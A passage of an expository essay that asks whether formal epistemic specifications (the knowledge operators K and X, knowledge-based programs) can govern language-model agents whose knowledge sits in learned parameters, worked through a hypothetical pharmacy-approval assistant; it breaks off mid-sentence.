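# Whether Epistemic Specifications Can Govern Agents Whose Knowledge Resides in Learned Parameters

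## What it means to specify an agent by what it knows

An epistemic specification states how an agent must behave in terms of what it knows or does not know. An example is "Stop sending the message once you know it has arrived." Computer scientists developed the theory of such specifications in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for networks of communicating machines, where a designer could in principle list every variable in every machine. Many of the agents people now want to govern are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters set by training, not written by a person. If such an agent knows anything, much of its knowledge resides in those parameters. Whether epistemic specifications still work for such agents is an open question.

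Suppose a pharmacy assistant is built on a language model, a neural network trained largely to predict text. A doctor prescribes a second drug to a patient who already takes one. The assistant may approve the prescription only if it knows (a) that the patient has no recorded allergy and (b) that the two drugs do not interact. Otherwise, it must pass the prescription to a human pharmacist. Fact (a) is in the patient's chart, which comes with the request. Fact (b) is not in the request, so if the assistant knows it, it learned it from pharmacology texts during training.

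A rule that ties an action to knowledge is a knowledge-conditioned requirement. The approval rule is a prohibition, because it forbids the agent to act unless it knows p. A duty requires the agent to act if it knows p, as in "If you know that the drugs interact, warn the doctor." An assistant can therefore obey the prohibition by never approving anything, but it may break the duty every day if it never warns anyone.

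Halpern (2000), in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, quotes the computer scientist Murray Mazer, who called epistemic specifications "surprisingly common" and gave the example of a database in which each site must know whether it has committed a transaction. Halpern adds two examples that don't mention knowledge, "do not send unnecessary messages" and "halt as soon as possible". Whether a message is unnecessary depends on what the recipient already knows, and no one can determine that from a single execution of the program.

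### Runs, points and the operator K

Philosophers had a formal logic of knowledge well before computer scientists took it up. The first book on it, Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief*, came out in 1962. Later work addressed more practical questions. In the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ask what a robot needs to know to open a safe, and how it knows whether it knows enough.

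In their model, every agent is in some local state at each moment, which comprises everything the agent has access to. The environment's state contains everything else that is relevant. A global state consists of all the agents' local states and the environment's state. A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to every moment. A point is a particular time in a particular run. A system is the set of all runs that the designer counts as possible. For a game of poker, the runs would cover every deal and every sequence of bids.

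Knowledge then has a short definition. An agent knows p at a point if p is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state. In symbols, with r(m) for the agent's local state at time m in run r:

K p holds at (r, m) if and only if p holds at every point (r′, m′) with r′(m′) = r(m).

This is information-based knowledge, written K throughout. In a toy version of the pharmacy, suppose the designer counts four runs as possible and only the moment of decision matters, so there are four points. The designer allows for both possibilities about the drugs because they do not want to build the pharmacological answer into the model.

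| Point | Allergy recorded? | Drugs interact? | Chart line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | "no allergy" |
| 2 | no | yes | "no allergy" |
| 3 | yes | no | "allergy" |
| 4 | yes | yes | "allergy" |

Suppose the assistant's local state is only the chart line, which reads "no allergy" at points 1 and 2 and nowhere else. No allergy is on record at either point, so K(no recorded allergy) holds at both. But the drugs interact at point 2, so K(no interaction) fails at both points, even though the drugs do not interact at point 1. The assistant therefore may not approve at either point. At points 3 and 4 it also lacks the knowledge about the allergy, so under the rule it never approves anything.

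A designer can change that result in two ways. The first is to give the assistant an accurate interaction table, so that its local state consists of the chart line plus an entry reading "safe" or "interacts". All four local states then differ, K(no recorded allergy) and K(no interaction) both hold at point 1, and the assistant may approve there. The second is to remove points 2 and 4 from the system, which a designer might do if certain that the drugs are compatible. K(no interaction) then holds at every remaining point, although nothing inside the assistant has changed.

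Halpern describes a small program with one instruction, which is to add 1 to y whenever the agent knows that x = 0. The agent can see y but not x. It never acts if x may start at any value, but it acts at every step if the designer stipulates that x starts at 0.

An agent cannot know a falsehood in this sense, because the point it occupies is always among the points compared. The wording of fact (a) therefore matters. If the designer allows runs in which a clerk left an allergy off the chart, an assistant that reads "no allergy" still knows that no allergy is *recorded*, but it no longer knows that the patient has none.

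K also does not require the agent to think. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe it as an external notion that the designer uses to reason about the system. Under this definition, even a wire in a circuit can know things, and an agent need not be able to answer questions based on what it knows.

### Programs that test for knowledge

Fagin and colleagues turned epistemic specifications into a kind of program. A knowledge-based program is a list of clauses that pair tests with actions, and the tests may include statements about what the agent knows. The pharmacy rule comes out like this:

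- if a prescription is waiting, and K(no recorded allergy) and K(no interaction), approve it;
- if a prescription is waiting, and either piece of knowledge is missing, refer it to the pharmacist.

"A prescription is waiting" is a standard test, which the assistant can settle by inspecting its own local state. The others are knowledge tests.

The format is attractive because it leaves open how the agent comes by its knowledge. In the textbook's running example, a sender must get one bit to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. An ordinary program has the sender repeat the bit until an acknowledgment arrives, while the knowledge-based program has it repeat the bit until it knows that the receiver has the bit. On an unreliable line, the two programs behave the same way. On a line that delivers every message immediately, the knowledge-based program requires only one message and no acknowledgment,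 because once the sender has sent the bit, it knows that the bit arrived. Likewise, the pharmacy rule applies unchanged whether the assistant knows fact (b) from a table, from a leaflet in the file or from training.

Nobody can run a knowledge-based program as written. Van der Meyden explains why in a set of lecture slides, *Knowledge-Based Programs*. To find the runs the program produces, one has to know which actions it enables at each point, which depends on the results of its knowledge tests. But evaluating a knowledge test means looking at every other point where the agent has the same local state, and finding those points requires the runs. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) says the definition looks circular but is "not viciously so".

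The way out is to treat the knowledge-based program as a specification and to check ordinary programs against it. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) gives a clear version of the procedure:

1. Write an ordinary program of the same shape, with a test on the agent's own variables in place of each knowledge test.
2. Work out the system that this ordinary program generates, given the possible starting states and the behaviour of the environment.
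3. Evaluate the original knowledge tests in that system.
4. Compare. If each substitute test is true exactly where the knowledge test it replaced is true, the ordinary program implements the knowledge-based one.

Let R(P) be the system that an ordinary program P generates, and let Pg(R) be the behaviour that results from evaluating the knowledge tests of Pg in the system R. Then P implements Pg when R(P) = R(Pg(R(P))). This makes R(P) a fixed point, because evaluating the tests in R(P) gives a behaviour that generates R(P) again.

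When the assistant's table is accurate, an ordinary program can implement the rule by replacing K(no recorded allergy) with "the chart line reads 'no allergy'" and K(no interaction) with "the table entry reads 'safe'". In the four-point system, each substitute is true at exactly the points where the original is. This changes if we add a fifth run in which the chart line reads "no allergy" and the drugs interact, but a misprint in the table lists them as safe. The assistant's local state in that run is the same as at point 1, so K(no interaction) is false at both, even though the table is right at point 1. The ordinary program still approves the prescription in both cases, so it no longer implements the rule.

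Like a fixed-point equation, a specification of what an agent should do given what it knows can have no solution, one, or several. Fagin and colleagues consider an agent with a single bit, initially 0. The instruction "Set the bit to 1 if you know that it will eventually be 1" has two implementations, one in which the agent sets the bit immediately and one in which it never does. The instruction "Set the bit to 1 if you know that it will never be 1" has no implementation.

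Their less contrived example is a robot that moves forward along a track in single steps, at moments it does not control, with a position sensor that may be off by one in either direction. It has to halt if it knows that it is at position 2, 3 or 4. One implementation is "halt if the sensor reads 3", because a reading of 3 is possible only at those positions. A robot that follows this program may pass through the region without ever getting a reading of 3, and so never halt. Another implementation is "halt if the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5". At position 4 the sensor can show only those readings, so the robot always stops by position 4. A reading of 5 could in general mean position 5 or 6, but this robot never reaches either, so the reading tells it that it is at position 4. The robot's knowledge therefore depends partly on what it would have done earlier.

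Adding a clock to the robot's local state leaves only the more useful behaviour. More generally, under mild conditions on the setting, a knowledge-based program has exactly one behaviour if the agents always know the time and the tests do not refer to the future. Theorists still work on programs outside that class. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) looks for interpretations in which the states a program can reach and the knowledge it tests for justify each other.

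The pharmacy rule largely avoids this problem, because whether the patient has a recorded allergy and whether two drugs interact do not depend on what the assistant does next. The hard part is the first step of the procedure, where someone has to write a test on the assistant's own state that can stand in for K(no interaction).

### Logical omniscience and the operator X

If the aim is to guide action, K has a well-known defect, which logicians call the problem of logical omniscience. Under K, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, because whatever follows logically from facts true at all the relevant points is also true at all of them.

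Suppose the patient's file contains two leaflets that the designer counts as reliable. According to one, the first drug blocks a certain enzyme. According to the other, the body needs that enzyme to clear the second drug, which otherwise builds up to a harmful level. The drugs interact in every run where the assistant has these leaflets, so K(the drugs interact) holds even if the assistant never combines the two facts. Cryptography gives a more extreme example. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has full knowledge of its content in the sense of K, because the scrambled text and the public encryption method together determine it, but this knowledge is useless without the secret key.

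Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, responded by putting the agent's means of working things out into the model. They split the local state into a pair (A, d), where A is an algorithm and d is the rest of the local state, the agent's data. The algorithm takes a statement p together with d and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". A new operator, X, stands for algorithmic knowledge:

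X p holds at a point if and only if A(p, d) = "Yes" for the agent's algorithm A and data d at that point.

A knowledge algorithm is a procedure that takes a statement p and the agent's local data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know p, which is weaker than p being false. "?" means that the algorithm could not determine whether the agent knows p. In both cases, the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge of p.

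The algorithm has to be part of the local state because the agent must know which algorithm to run. For example, an agent could run two trivial algorithms, one that always returns "Yes" and one that always returns "No". On any given question at any given point, one of the two is right, but being able to run either doesn't give the agent a way of telling whether it knows p.

The split captures differences in skill. Two blackjack players who see the same cards may differ in what they can work out from them because one has a better method. The split also avoids omniscience, since an algorithm that returns "Yes" to some statements need not return "Yes" to their consequences. The pharmacy assistant may therefore have X for each leaflet but not for the interaction.

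So far X is only a kind of belief, because an algorithm can return "Yes" to anything. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only where K p holds and "No" only where K p fails. It is complete if it always returns "Yes" or "No" rather than "?". If the algorithm is sound, X p implies K p and therefore p. If it is also complete, X and K coincide.

Soundness rules out lucky guesses as well as wrong answers. In the four-point example, suppose the assistant sees only the chart line and its algorithm always returns "Yes" to "the drugs do not interact". That answer is true at point 1, but the algorithm is still unsound there. K(no interaction) fails because the assistant would have returned the same answer at point 2, where the drugs do interact.

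At the other extreme, an algorithm that returns "?" to everything is sound. With it, the assistant would never approve a prescription and so would never break the prohibition. Soundness is enough to make a prohibition safe when X replaces K in the test, but a duty also needs completeness. If the assistant must warn the doctor whenever it knows that the drugs interact, it will fail to do so wherever K(the drugs interact) holds but the algorithm returns "?".

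Completeness for all statements at all points is too much to ask, and Halpern and colleagues observe that a program doesn't need it, because the program contains a finite number of knowledge tests and the agent encounters them only in certain local states. They therefore define completeness relative to a set of statements and a set of local data. For the pharmacy, the statements would be that the patient has no recorded allergy and that a given pair of stocked drugs does not interact, and the local data would be those with a prescription waiting. The algorithm may return "?" in all other cases.

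An agent can actually run a program whose tests use X instead of K. Halpern and colleagues suggest that designers often have X in mind anyway. An engineer who writes "once A knows that B has the message, A stops sending" usually means that A stops when an acknowledgment arrives. A might have been able to infer the delivery earlier, from a message that a third machine could have sent only after B received the original, but few engineers would expect A to look for that.

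*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares X with three other remedies for omniscience: listing the statements the agent knows, requiring that the agent be aware of a statement before it can know it, and including logically impossible worlds among those the agent considers. It concludes that the choice depends on the application. Philosophers continue to propose new logics to address the problem. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019), for example, presents one that considers a sentence's topic as well as its truth conditions. For an agent that has to act on its knowledge, X has the advantage of identifying what one would have to build or find, which is an algorithm that returns dependable answers.

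### How a trained network differs

In the examples so far, the designer can point to the sensor reading, table entry, or acknowledgment in memory that carries the knowledge. There is usually nothing comparable to point to for a fact that a neural network learned in training.

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on numbers called learned parameters, or weights. These numbers start out close to random. Training runs the model on huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made its predictions slightly better. After training, the parameters no longer change, so the model uses the same ones to process every patient's prescription.

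The input record is the text and tool results that the model has received in the current task, such as the prescription, the chart and perhaps a reply from a hospital database. It changes from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its parameters and the input record on the way to its output. The model computes them again for each request, and they vary with the details of the input, including its wording.

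Fact (a) fits the older picture fairly well. It is a line in the input record, and a programmer can search for it, compare it with the hospital's files, or delete it and see what happens, though its presence does not guarantee that the model uses it. Fact (b) does not fit, because no line of code or row of a table stores the statement that these two drugs do not interact. The model learned it from many passages of text, each of which shifted a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and the same parameters also contribute to the model's grammar, arithmetic and French. An observer finds a tendency to produce the right words in answer to a suitable question, but the same question in different words may not produce them.

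If an agent's knowledge resides in learned parameters, its local state has to be some combination of parameters, input record and activations, but the theory doesn't determine which, or where the algorithm ends and the data begin. This also makes it hard to begin implementing a knowledge-based program, because the designer must first translate each knowledge condition into a test on the local state. The designer can translate K(no recorded allergy) into "the chart line reads 'no allergy'", but has no variable to test for K(no interaction).

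### Three questions and four views

The most basic question is whether anyone can ascribe knowledge of fact (b) to the assistant at all, and if so, in what sense of "know". A designer who answers yes still has to find out whether the assistant knows the fact in a particular case. The available methods are to ask it, to take a confidence score from its output, or to read its activations. Each is a query procedure, and the designer must determine whether any of them is sound and complete enough, on the statements that the specification mentions, to serve as the knowledge algorithm. Even a perfect query procedure would not establish that the assistant complies with the specification by approving prescriptions only when it has the required knowledge. Someone would have to check that separately, by proof or by trial.

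Views on these questions fall roughly into four camps. The first treats knowledge as information that the designer ascribes to the agent from outside, as with K, and counts learned parameters as part of the local state. The second holds that an agent knows whatever a suitable query procedure returns "Yes" to, as with X. The third says an agent knows a fact only if it has belief-like internal states that represent the fact and guide what the agent does. The fourth would leave the model's own knowledge out of the specification and write the rule about an external record, such as an interaction database that people can read and an ordinary program can consult before any approval goes through.

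## The view that knowledge is information the designer ascribes

In their 1986 paper on machine knowledge, Fagin and colleagues distinguish two ways of deciding what a machine knows. In the classical approach, a machine knows that the door is open if one of its data structures contains a formula with that meaning. In the alternative, which they call the situated-automata approach, what a machine knows depends on the information its state carries, whatever the format. If the needle on a gauge points to 40 only when the tank is 40% full, then the needle's position carries that information even though the gauge contains no formulas. K formalizes the situated-automata approach.

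The definition of K requires only that a system have local states and take part in runs, so K applies to a trained network as it does to a gauge. Looking for stored symbols works badly with a network because its parameters contain no symbolic formulas. A designer who uses K can leave open whether the network has beliefs, concepts or anything like an inner language.

K also suits specifications because, within a given system, whether K p holds depends only on the agent's local state, since any two points with the same local state are compared with the same set of points. Every knowledge test can therefore in principle be replaced exactly by a list of the local states at which it is true. It also follows that when an agent lacks K p, it has K(not K p). Philosophers dispute this principle for humans, who are often unaware of their own ignorance, but Fagin and colleagues point out that it is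 uncontroversial for an external, information-based notion. For the pharmacy rule, this means that "approve" and "refer" never both apply in the same local state.

Treating networks as agents in a system of runs is also established practice. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify agents built from neural networks with memory, in environments the agents only partly observe. Their specifications describe how events unfold over time and do not mention knowledge, but the setting already contains what is needed to interpret K.

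### A fact in the input record

Let the pharmacy assistant's local state be its parameters and its input record. The designer counts every patient and every chart as possible, and assumes that the hospital's software copies the allergy field into the request correctly. Then no allergy is on record at any point where the input record contains the line "no allergy", so K(no recorded allergy) holds at every such point. To establish this, the designer must understand the copying software but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

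K also gives sensible verdicts when things go wrong. Suppose that a patient can type the words "no allergy" into a free-text field, and that they reach the assistant looking exactly like the chart line. Some runs then contain the words and a recorded allergy, K fails, and the designer has reason to give the chart a channel that patients cannot write to. (What a tool result must contain to count as good evidence is a matter for trials.)

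This view also accounts for forgetting. Fagin and colleagues call an agent's knowledge cumulative if its local state always preserves its whole history, and they note that a machine with finitely many states generally cannot do this. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If a long session pushes the chart line out of the input record and nothing else in the record depends on it, the local state is the same whether or not the patient has a recorded allergy. K(no recorded allergy) then becomes false, as it should.

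### A fact in the parameters

The rest of this subsection derives the verdict on fact (b), that the two drugs do not interact, from the definition. Fagin and colleagues did not make this argument themselves, since they wrote about sensors, robots and processors.

The simplest choice is to let every run share the actual pharmacology. If the drugs do not interact, K(no interaction) then holds at every point for every agent, as in the four-point example without points 2 and 4. An untrained network with random parameters "knows" it as well as an experienced pharmacist does. Since knowing that the drugs do not interact is now equivalent to their not interacting, the prohibition becomes "approve only if the drugs do not interact", which is an ordinary safety property. The duty becomes "warn the doctor whenever they interact", which an untrained network cannot do selectively.

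Suppose instead that the pharmacology varies from run to run while the parameters stay the same, as they would if the designer started from a finished network. The parameters then carry no information about whether the drugs interact, because they are the same either way. However well trained, the network would know no more pharmacology than the random one. Training can make a difference to K only if the runs begin before training, so that differences in the pharmacology can lead to different training texts and, through them, different parameters.

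Fagin and colleagues have a device that fits this. For each state e of the environment, they let L(e) be the set of local states in which an agent could start out. Their example is a sensor in a place where two facts hold, which may register both facts, one of them or neither. Now let e be the pharmacology of a world and L(e) the set of parameter settings that training could produce in it, so that training becomes one very long observation. At the start of a task, before the input record adds anything, the condition is:

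K(no interaction) holds at parameters θ if and only if the drugs do not interact in any world e with θ in L(e).

Once there is an input record, the condition applies to the parameters and the record together, so K(no interaction) holds only if no world in which the drugs interact could have produced both.

A small example has two worlds and three possible bodies of training text. In it, the training procedure always turns the same text into the same parameters, and the prescription and chart are the same in every run.

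| Run | Do the drugs interact? | Training text on this pair | Resulting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | reports that the pair is safe | A |
| 2 | no | does not mention the pair | B |
| 3 | yes | warns against the pair | C |
| 4 | yes | does not mention the pair | B |

The results are what one would hope for. Parameters A occur only in run 1, so K(no interaction) holds there. Parameters C occur only in run 3, so K(the drugs interact) holds there. Parameters B occur in both worlds, so in runs 2 and 4 the assistant doesn't know whether the drugs interact and must refer the prescription to the pharmacist. An untrained network would have the same parameters in all four runs, so it would know nothing about the pair.

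We can add a fifth run, in which the drugs interact but the training text reports that they are safe, perhaps because a manufacturer withheld an unfavourable trial. The text is identical to that in run 1, so training again produces parameters A. K(no interaction) now fails in run 1, although nothing in run 1 has changed and its text is still true. This happens however unlikely the fifth run is, because K does not take the probability of runs into account.

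The verdict also depends on trivial details. Suppose the misleading text in the fifth run contains one additional sentence, about football. Training then produces slightly different numbers, A′. No other run leads to A′, so K(no interaction) is restored in run 1, and K(the drugs interact) holds in the fifth run, even though the network there has learned from its text that the drugs are safe and would presumably say so if asked.

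A designer can remove this oddity by assuming that people in one world could write, by mistake, anything that people in the other world could write. This seems roughly true of human authors. But then any parameters that can arise in one world can also arise in the other, so K(no interaction) holds nowhere.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large training corpora often contain many factual errors and that models have been found to repeat them, though later stages of training remove some. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also mentions deliberate misinformation, and gives a bound under which a fixed error rate in the text leaves some risk of false output, however much text there is. So a designer can't rely on the volume of text to exclude the fifth run.

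### The designer's choice of runs

A defender of K can reply that none of this is special to neural networks. The robot on its track could know its position only because the designer stipulated that its sensor is never off by more than one.

Fagin and colleagues give an example of how much can depend on such stipulations. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. They show that Alice cannot be in this position if p is a fact about the weather and she and Bob observe the weather separately, forget nothing and can always exchange messages. But if p is "the line between us works", Alice is in this position when she has sent Bob a greeting and has not yet received a reply, because p now affects whether messages arrive. They conclude that any reasonable analysis of knowledge has to take the properties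 of the system into account. A defender could say that the training text is one more such property.

This is correct, and it answers the complaint that K is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the assumption about training text any easier to check. An engineer can measure a position sensor's error on a bench. The corresponding assumption for fact (b) is that if the two drugs interacted dangerously, the literature could not have reported the pair as safe, and that is a claim about everyone who writes about drugs. A designer could make the assumption more plausible by training the assistant only on a handbook whose every entry experts had checked, since it would then be about those experts. But a hospital with such a handbook could use an ordinary program to look up the pair.

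### Knowledge with high probability

The other natural reply is that K asks for too much. Engineers rarely demand that a failure be impossible, and a designer could settle for knowledge with high probability. The assistant would count as knowing that the drugs do not interact if, among the runs that lead to its present local state, those without an interaction have a combined probability of at least 99%:

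P(no interaction | local state) ≥ 0.99.

The classic treatment is Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*. Applied to the five runs, with invented numbers and with the fifth run's text identical to that of run 1, the weaker condition works rather well. Say that 10% of drug pairs interact. If a pair is safe, there is a 60% chance that the training text reports this and a 40% chance that it does not mention the pair. If a pair interacts, there is a 57% chance of a warning, a 40% chance of silence and a 3% chance of a false report that the pair is safe. Then:

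- Parameters A arise with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from a safe pair and 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 from a dangerous one. The probability of no interaction is 0.54 / 0.543, or about 99.4%, and the assistant may approve.
- Parameters B arise with probability 0.36 from a safe pair and 0.04 from a dangerous one. The probability of no interaction is 90%, and the assistant must refer.

A single misleading corpus no longer destroys the assistant's knowledge. The football sentence no longer matters either, as long as the designer's model gives it the same probability in both worlds, because it then doesn't change how probable one world is relative to the other.

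Unlike K, high probability does not guarantee truth. In the fifth run, the assistant "knows" to the 99% standard that the drugs are safe when they are not. With these numbers, that happens about once in every 181 times that training leads to parameters A. A hospital might accept that rate.

An agent can also have this kind of knowledge about each of several facts without knowing that all of them are true. Suppose the patient already takes five medicines, and the assistant assigns a 99.4% probability that the new drug is safe with each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five combinations are safe is about 97%. The assistant may then know that each combination is safe without knowing that all five are, so the designer has to decide which kind of knowledge the rule refers to.

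The verdict also depends on error rates that are hard to measure. If false reports of safety occur for 10% of dangerous pairs instead of 3%, the figure for parameters A drops to about 98.2%, and the assistant may no longer approve anything. The threshold is roughly 5.5%, and it is not obvious how anyone could measure the rate of undiscovered errors that accurately. Some events may have no rate to measure. Halpern and Tuttle treat choices that have no natural probability as the moves of an adversary, and assign probabilities only once those moves are fixed. Someone who deliberately plants false drug reports is such an adversary. If the designer must allow for an adversary who can always get a false report into the training text, the 3% for dangerous pairs becomes 100%, and the probability of no interaction given parameters A falls to 0.54 / 0.64, or about 84%.

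### A model of the training process

With or without probabilities, the designer has to supply a model of the training process. The model must describe which worlds are possible, what text people would write in each, and what parameters training would produce from each body of text. The developers' records are not enough to determine this model, even if they include every document and every line of training code, because they describe only one run, and K depends on what training would have produced in other possible worlds.

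Kalai and Vempala (2024) developed a suitable model for a different purpose in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In their model, a world is drawn at random and determines how likely each document is. The training text is a sample of documents from that world, and a learning algorithm turns the sample into a language model. For their proof, they reverse this order, starting from the training text and asking which worlds might have produced it. This is the comparison that K requires, with probabilities added.

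They can prove things about this model because it is so simple. The world never changes, each document is an independent draw containing at most one of the facts at issue, and all of those facts are true. They acknowledge that real training data is not like this. The facts are also arbitrary, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, so the text contains no evidence about the ones it leaves out.

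Their main result concerns models that are calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur. Such a model must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text, less some small terms. Facts that appear once matter because of a statistical rule of thumb that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the next birthdays encountered will not be in the sample. In the latest version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cover questions put to the model and training text that contains "I don't know". They still assume error-free text, and expect errors in it to make the problem worse.

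This view mostly gives a designer who wants to use K a way to establish ignorance. If two worlds could have produced the same training text, training could have produced the same parameters in both, so the parameters cannot carry more information about the world than the text did. If one of the drugs came onto the market after the developers had collected their text, the designer can often conclude, without looking inside the network, that the assistant does not know about the interaction. Some interactions are predictable, though. If every drug of a certain type blocks the same enzyme, older texts may contain enough information to predict the interaction. Establishing ignorance is useful for a prohibition, where ignorance means referring the case to a human.

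Establishing that the assistant does know is much harder. It requires assuming that the training text is true, which is false, and describing what information about this pair survives training, which Kalai and Vempala's model does not do. Models presumably make few errors about a widely prescribed pair with a warning on thousands of labels, just as they rarely get the capital of France wrong. It is hard to say whether the assistant knows about a rare pair with a single case report, and nobody appears to have a model of how large networks train that could be used to decide such cases.

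### Information the agent cannot use

Even if someone had such a model, and it showed that the assistant's parameters could only have arisen in a world where the drugs interact, the assistant might still be unable to use the information. Halpern and colleagues make this point with the encrypted message that nobody can read without the key. The same applies to the fifth run with the football sentence. Its parameters determine that the drugs interact, but to learn this from them, someone would have to work out which texts each world could have produced and what parameters training on each would have resulted in, and the assistant doesn't do that.

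An appendix to the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues contains an encryption example for language models. The training text consists of questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?" with correct answers, all based on one secret key. Given enough examples, typically only one key will fit, so in principle the text and a new question determine the answer. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can find it. The probability of a wrong decryption is at least

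1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ,

where M is the number of possible messages, δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and β measures how far the model beats chance at telling true decryptions from false ones. With a million possible messages, perfect calibration and a β of 0.01, the model is wrong about 99% of the time. It could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then it would no longer be calibrated. A model that had memorised all the examples would thus have K of nearly every answer and give almost none of them.

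Fagin and colleagues would not be troubled by this, since they offer K only as a tool for the designer's analysis. It becomes a problem when a specification uses K to direct the agent's actions. A prohibition still works fairly well, because K implies truth. If K(no interaction) holds, approving the prescription does no harm, even if the assistant approved it for no reason. But a duty such as "If you know that the drugs interact, warn the doctor" fails, because it would require a warning in the fifth run with the football sentence, where the assistant has learned only that the pair is safe.

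If K is replaced with X in the rule, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, the rule still depends on K, because soundness is judged against K. If authors are fallible in the way described above, K(no interaction) is false everywhere, so a sound algorithm can never return "Yes" when asked about it. Even a network that gave the right answer for every pair of drugs in the pharmacopoeia would therefore count as unsound.

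## The view that knowledge is what a query procedure returns

On the second view, an agent knows p if a suitable procedure returns "Yes" when queried about p. The argument for this view is that the pharmacy assistant's decision can depend on a fact only if some process available to it works out that fact in time. Information that no process extracts makes no difference to the assistant's behaviour, which is why the duty to warn the doctor failed under K.

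The view also fits what designers write. A hospital that writes "approve only if you know that the drugs do not interact" presumably means that the assistant must run a particular check, just as the engineer has an acknowledgment in mind. Halpern and colleagues call a program whose tests use X an algorithmic program. They expect designers to think in terms of K, which is often easier, and then replace K with X so that the program can run.

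Computer security offers a good example of this view. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) describe an eavesdropper that can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already holds, but cannot break the encryption. Its knowledge algorithm searches for a way to extract a given message using these steps, and returns "Yes" if it finds one and "?" otherwise. The algorithm is sound, and it captures what a protocol designer worries about, which is what an attacker can extract from the traffic. In this example the theorist wrote the algorithm, but for a trained network someone first has to decide what the algorithm is.

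### Where the algorithm ends and the data begin

Halpern and colleagues say that the line between algorithm and data can be drawn in more than one place, and that the right choice depends on the application. A secret key, for instance, can be data that a general decryption procedure reads, or part of the procedure itself. A designer can divide a network into algorithm and data in at least three ways.

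One option is to treat the parameters as the algorithm and the input record as the data. Two models that read the same chart and reach different answers then differ in method, like the two blackjack players. Since Halpern and colleagues use the algorithm to represent knowing how and the data to represent knowing that, everything the assistant learned about pharmacology becomes know-how. This is an odd way to describe fact (b), but it doesn't create a problem for the formalism.

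The designer can instead treat the parameters as data, along with the input record, and use a fixed question-and-answer routine as the algorithm. The routine puts p into a standard question, runs the network, takes the most probable answer and converts it into "Yes", "No" or "?". Fact (b) is now in the data, but what the assistant knows also depends on the routine. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between a model's explicit and implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what one can reliably get by sampling the model's answers to well-chosen prompts, and it varies with the method of picking answers from the model's probabilities. Implicit knowledge is whatever any algorithm with access to those probabilities can work out with a fixed amount of computation. One such algorithm compares the probability the model gives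 a statement after the words "The following statement is true" with the probability it gives the same statement after "The following statement is false".

These two routines may return different answers for the same network, so a designer who takes this view has to specify which one to use. The routine also has to be fairly simple. If it contained its own interaction table, it would return the right answer for any network, including an untrained one.

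The third option is to let both parts of the local state mix algorithm and data, which may be closest to what happens inside a network. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which continent a country is in. In the activations at the end of the question, they separated a component that specifies the country from one that carries the continent. When they reversed the country component in a small Qwen model, both the later continent component and the answer changed. The country component thus works like an instruction about what to fetch, and the continent component like the fetched data, although the same parameters help produce both. In a Llama model, however, they found no sustained range of layers where changing the country component had such an effect.

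For a given overall computation, what counts as the algorithm doesn't affect whether X p holds. It does affect soundness, because Halpern and colleagues define soundness for an algorithm at every point where the agent uses that algorithm. Soundness is a claim about one trained model if the parameters are the algorithm, but about every network that training could have produced if the algorithm is a question-and-answer routine applied to them. A hospital that deploys a single frozen model needs only the claim about that model. A regulator who wants to approve a test once and use it on all later versions needs the broader claim, which is much harder to establish.

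### Whose algorithm it is

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's own state, as the always-"Yes" and always-"No" algorithms showed. This requirement also settles some practical cases.

Suppose the software around the assistant makes it answer "Do these two drugs interact?" before each decision and keeps the answer in the assistant's input record. This arrangement can qualify as the assistant's own algorithm, because the assistant produces the answer in its local state and its later steps can depend on that answer. A researcher who asks the same question in a separate session learns what the assistant would answer, but the session that handles the prescription doesn't contain that answer.

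The same goes for a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a fact from the network's activations. If the probe indicates that the drugs interact, the researcher has learned something but the assistant has not, unless the researcher feeds the result back to it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would need an external tool. They then wrote the result into the start of the model's response, for example as "I need to use a tool for this question", and let the model continue. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Despite the paper's title, a model without this feedback does not have the knowledge in the sense of X, at least not through the probe, although the model and probe together do.

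This depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the agent. Halpern and Pucella face the same choice with a robot's distance sensor. They can put the reading in the robot's local state or let the knowledge algorithm consult the sensor directly. They leave the choice to the modeller, who must make sure that the algorithm uses no information unavailable to the agent. For a specification, it seems reasonable to also require that the algorithm's result reach whatever process selects the action.

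### Converting a model's answers

In the definition of X, "No" means that the agent does not know p. When a language model answers "No" to "Do these two drugs interact?", it usually means that they do not. The designer therefore has to convert the answers:

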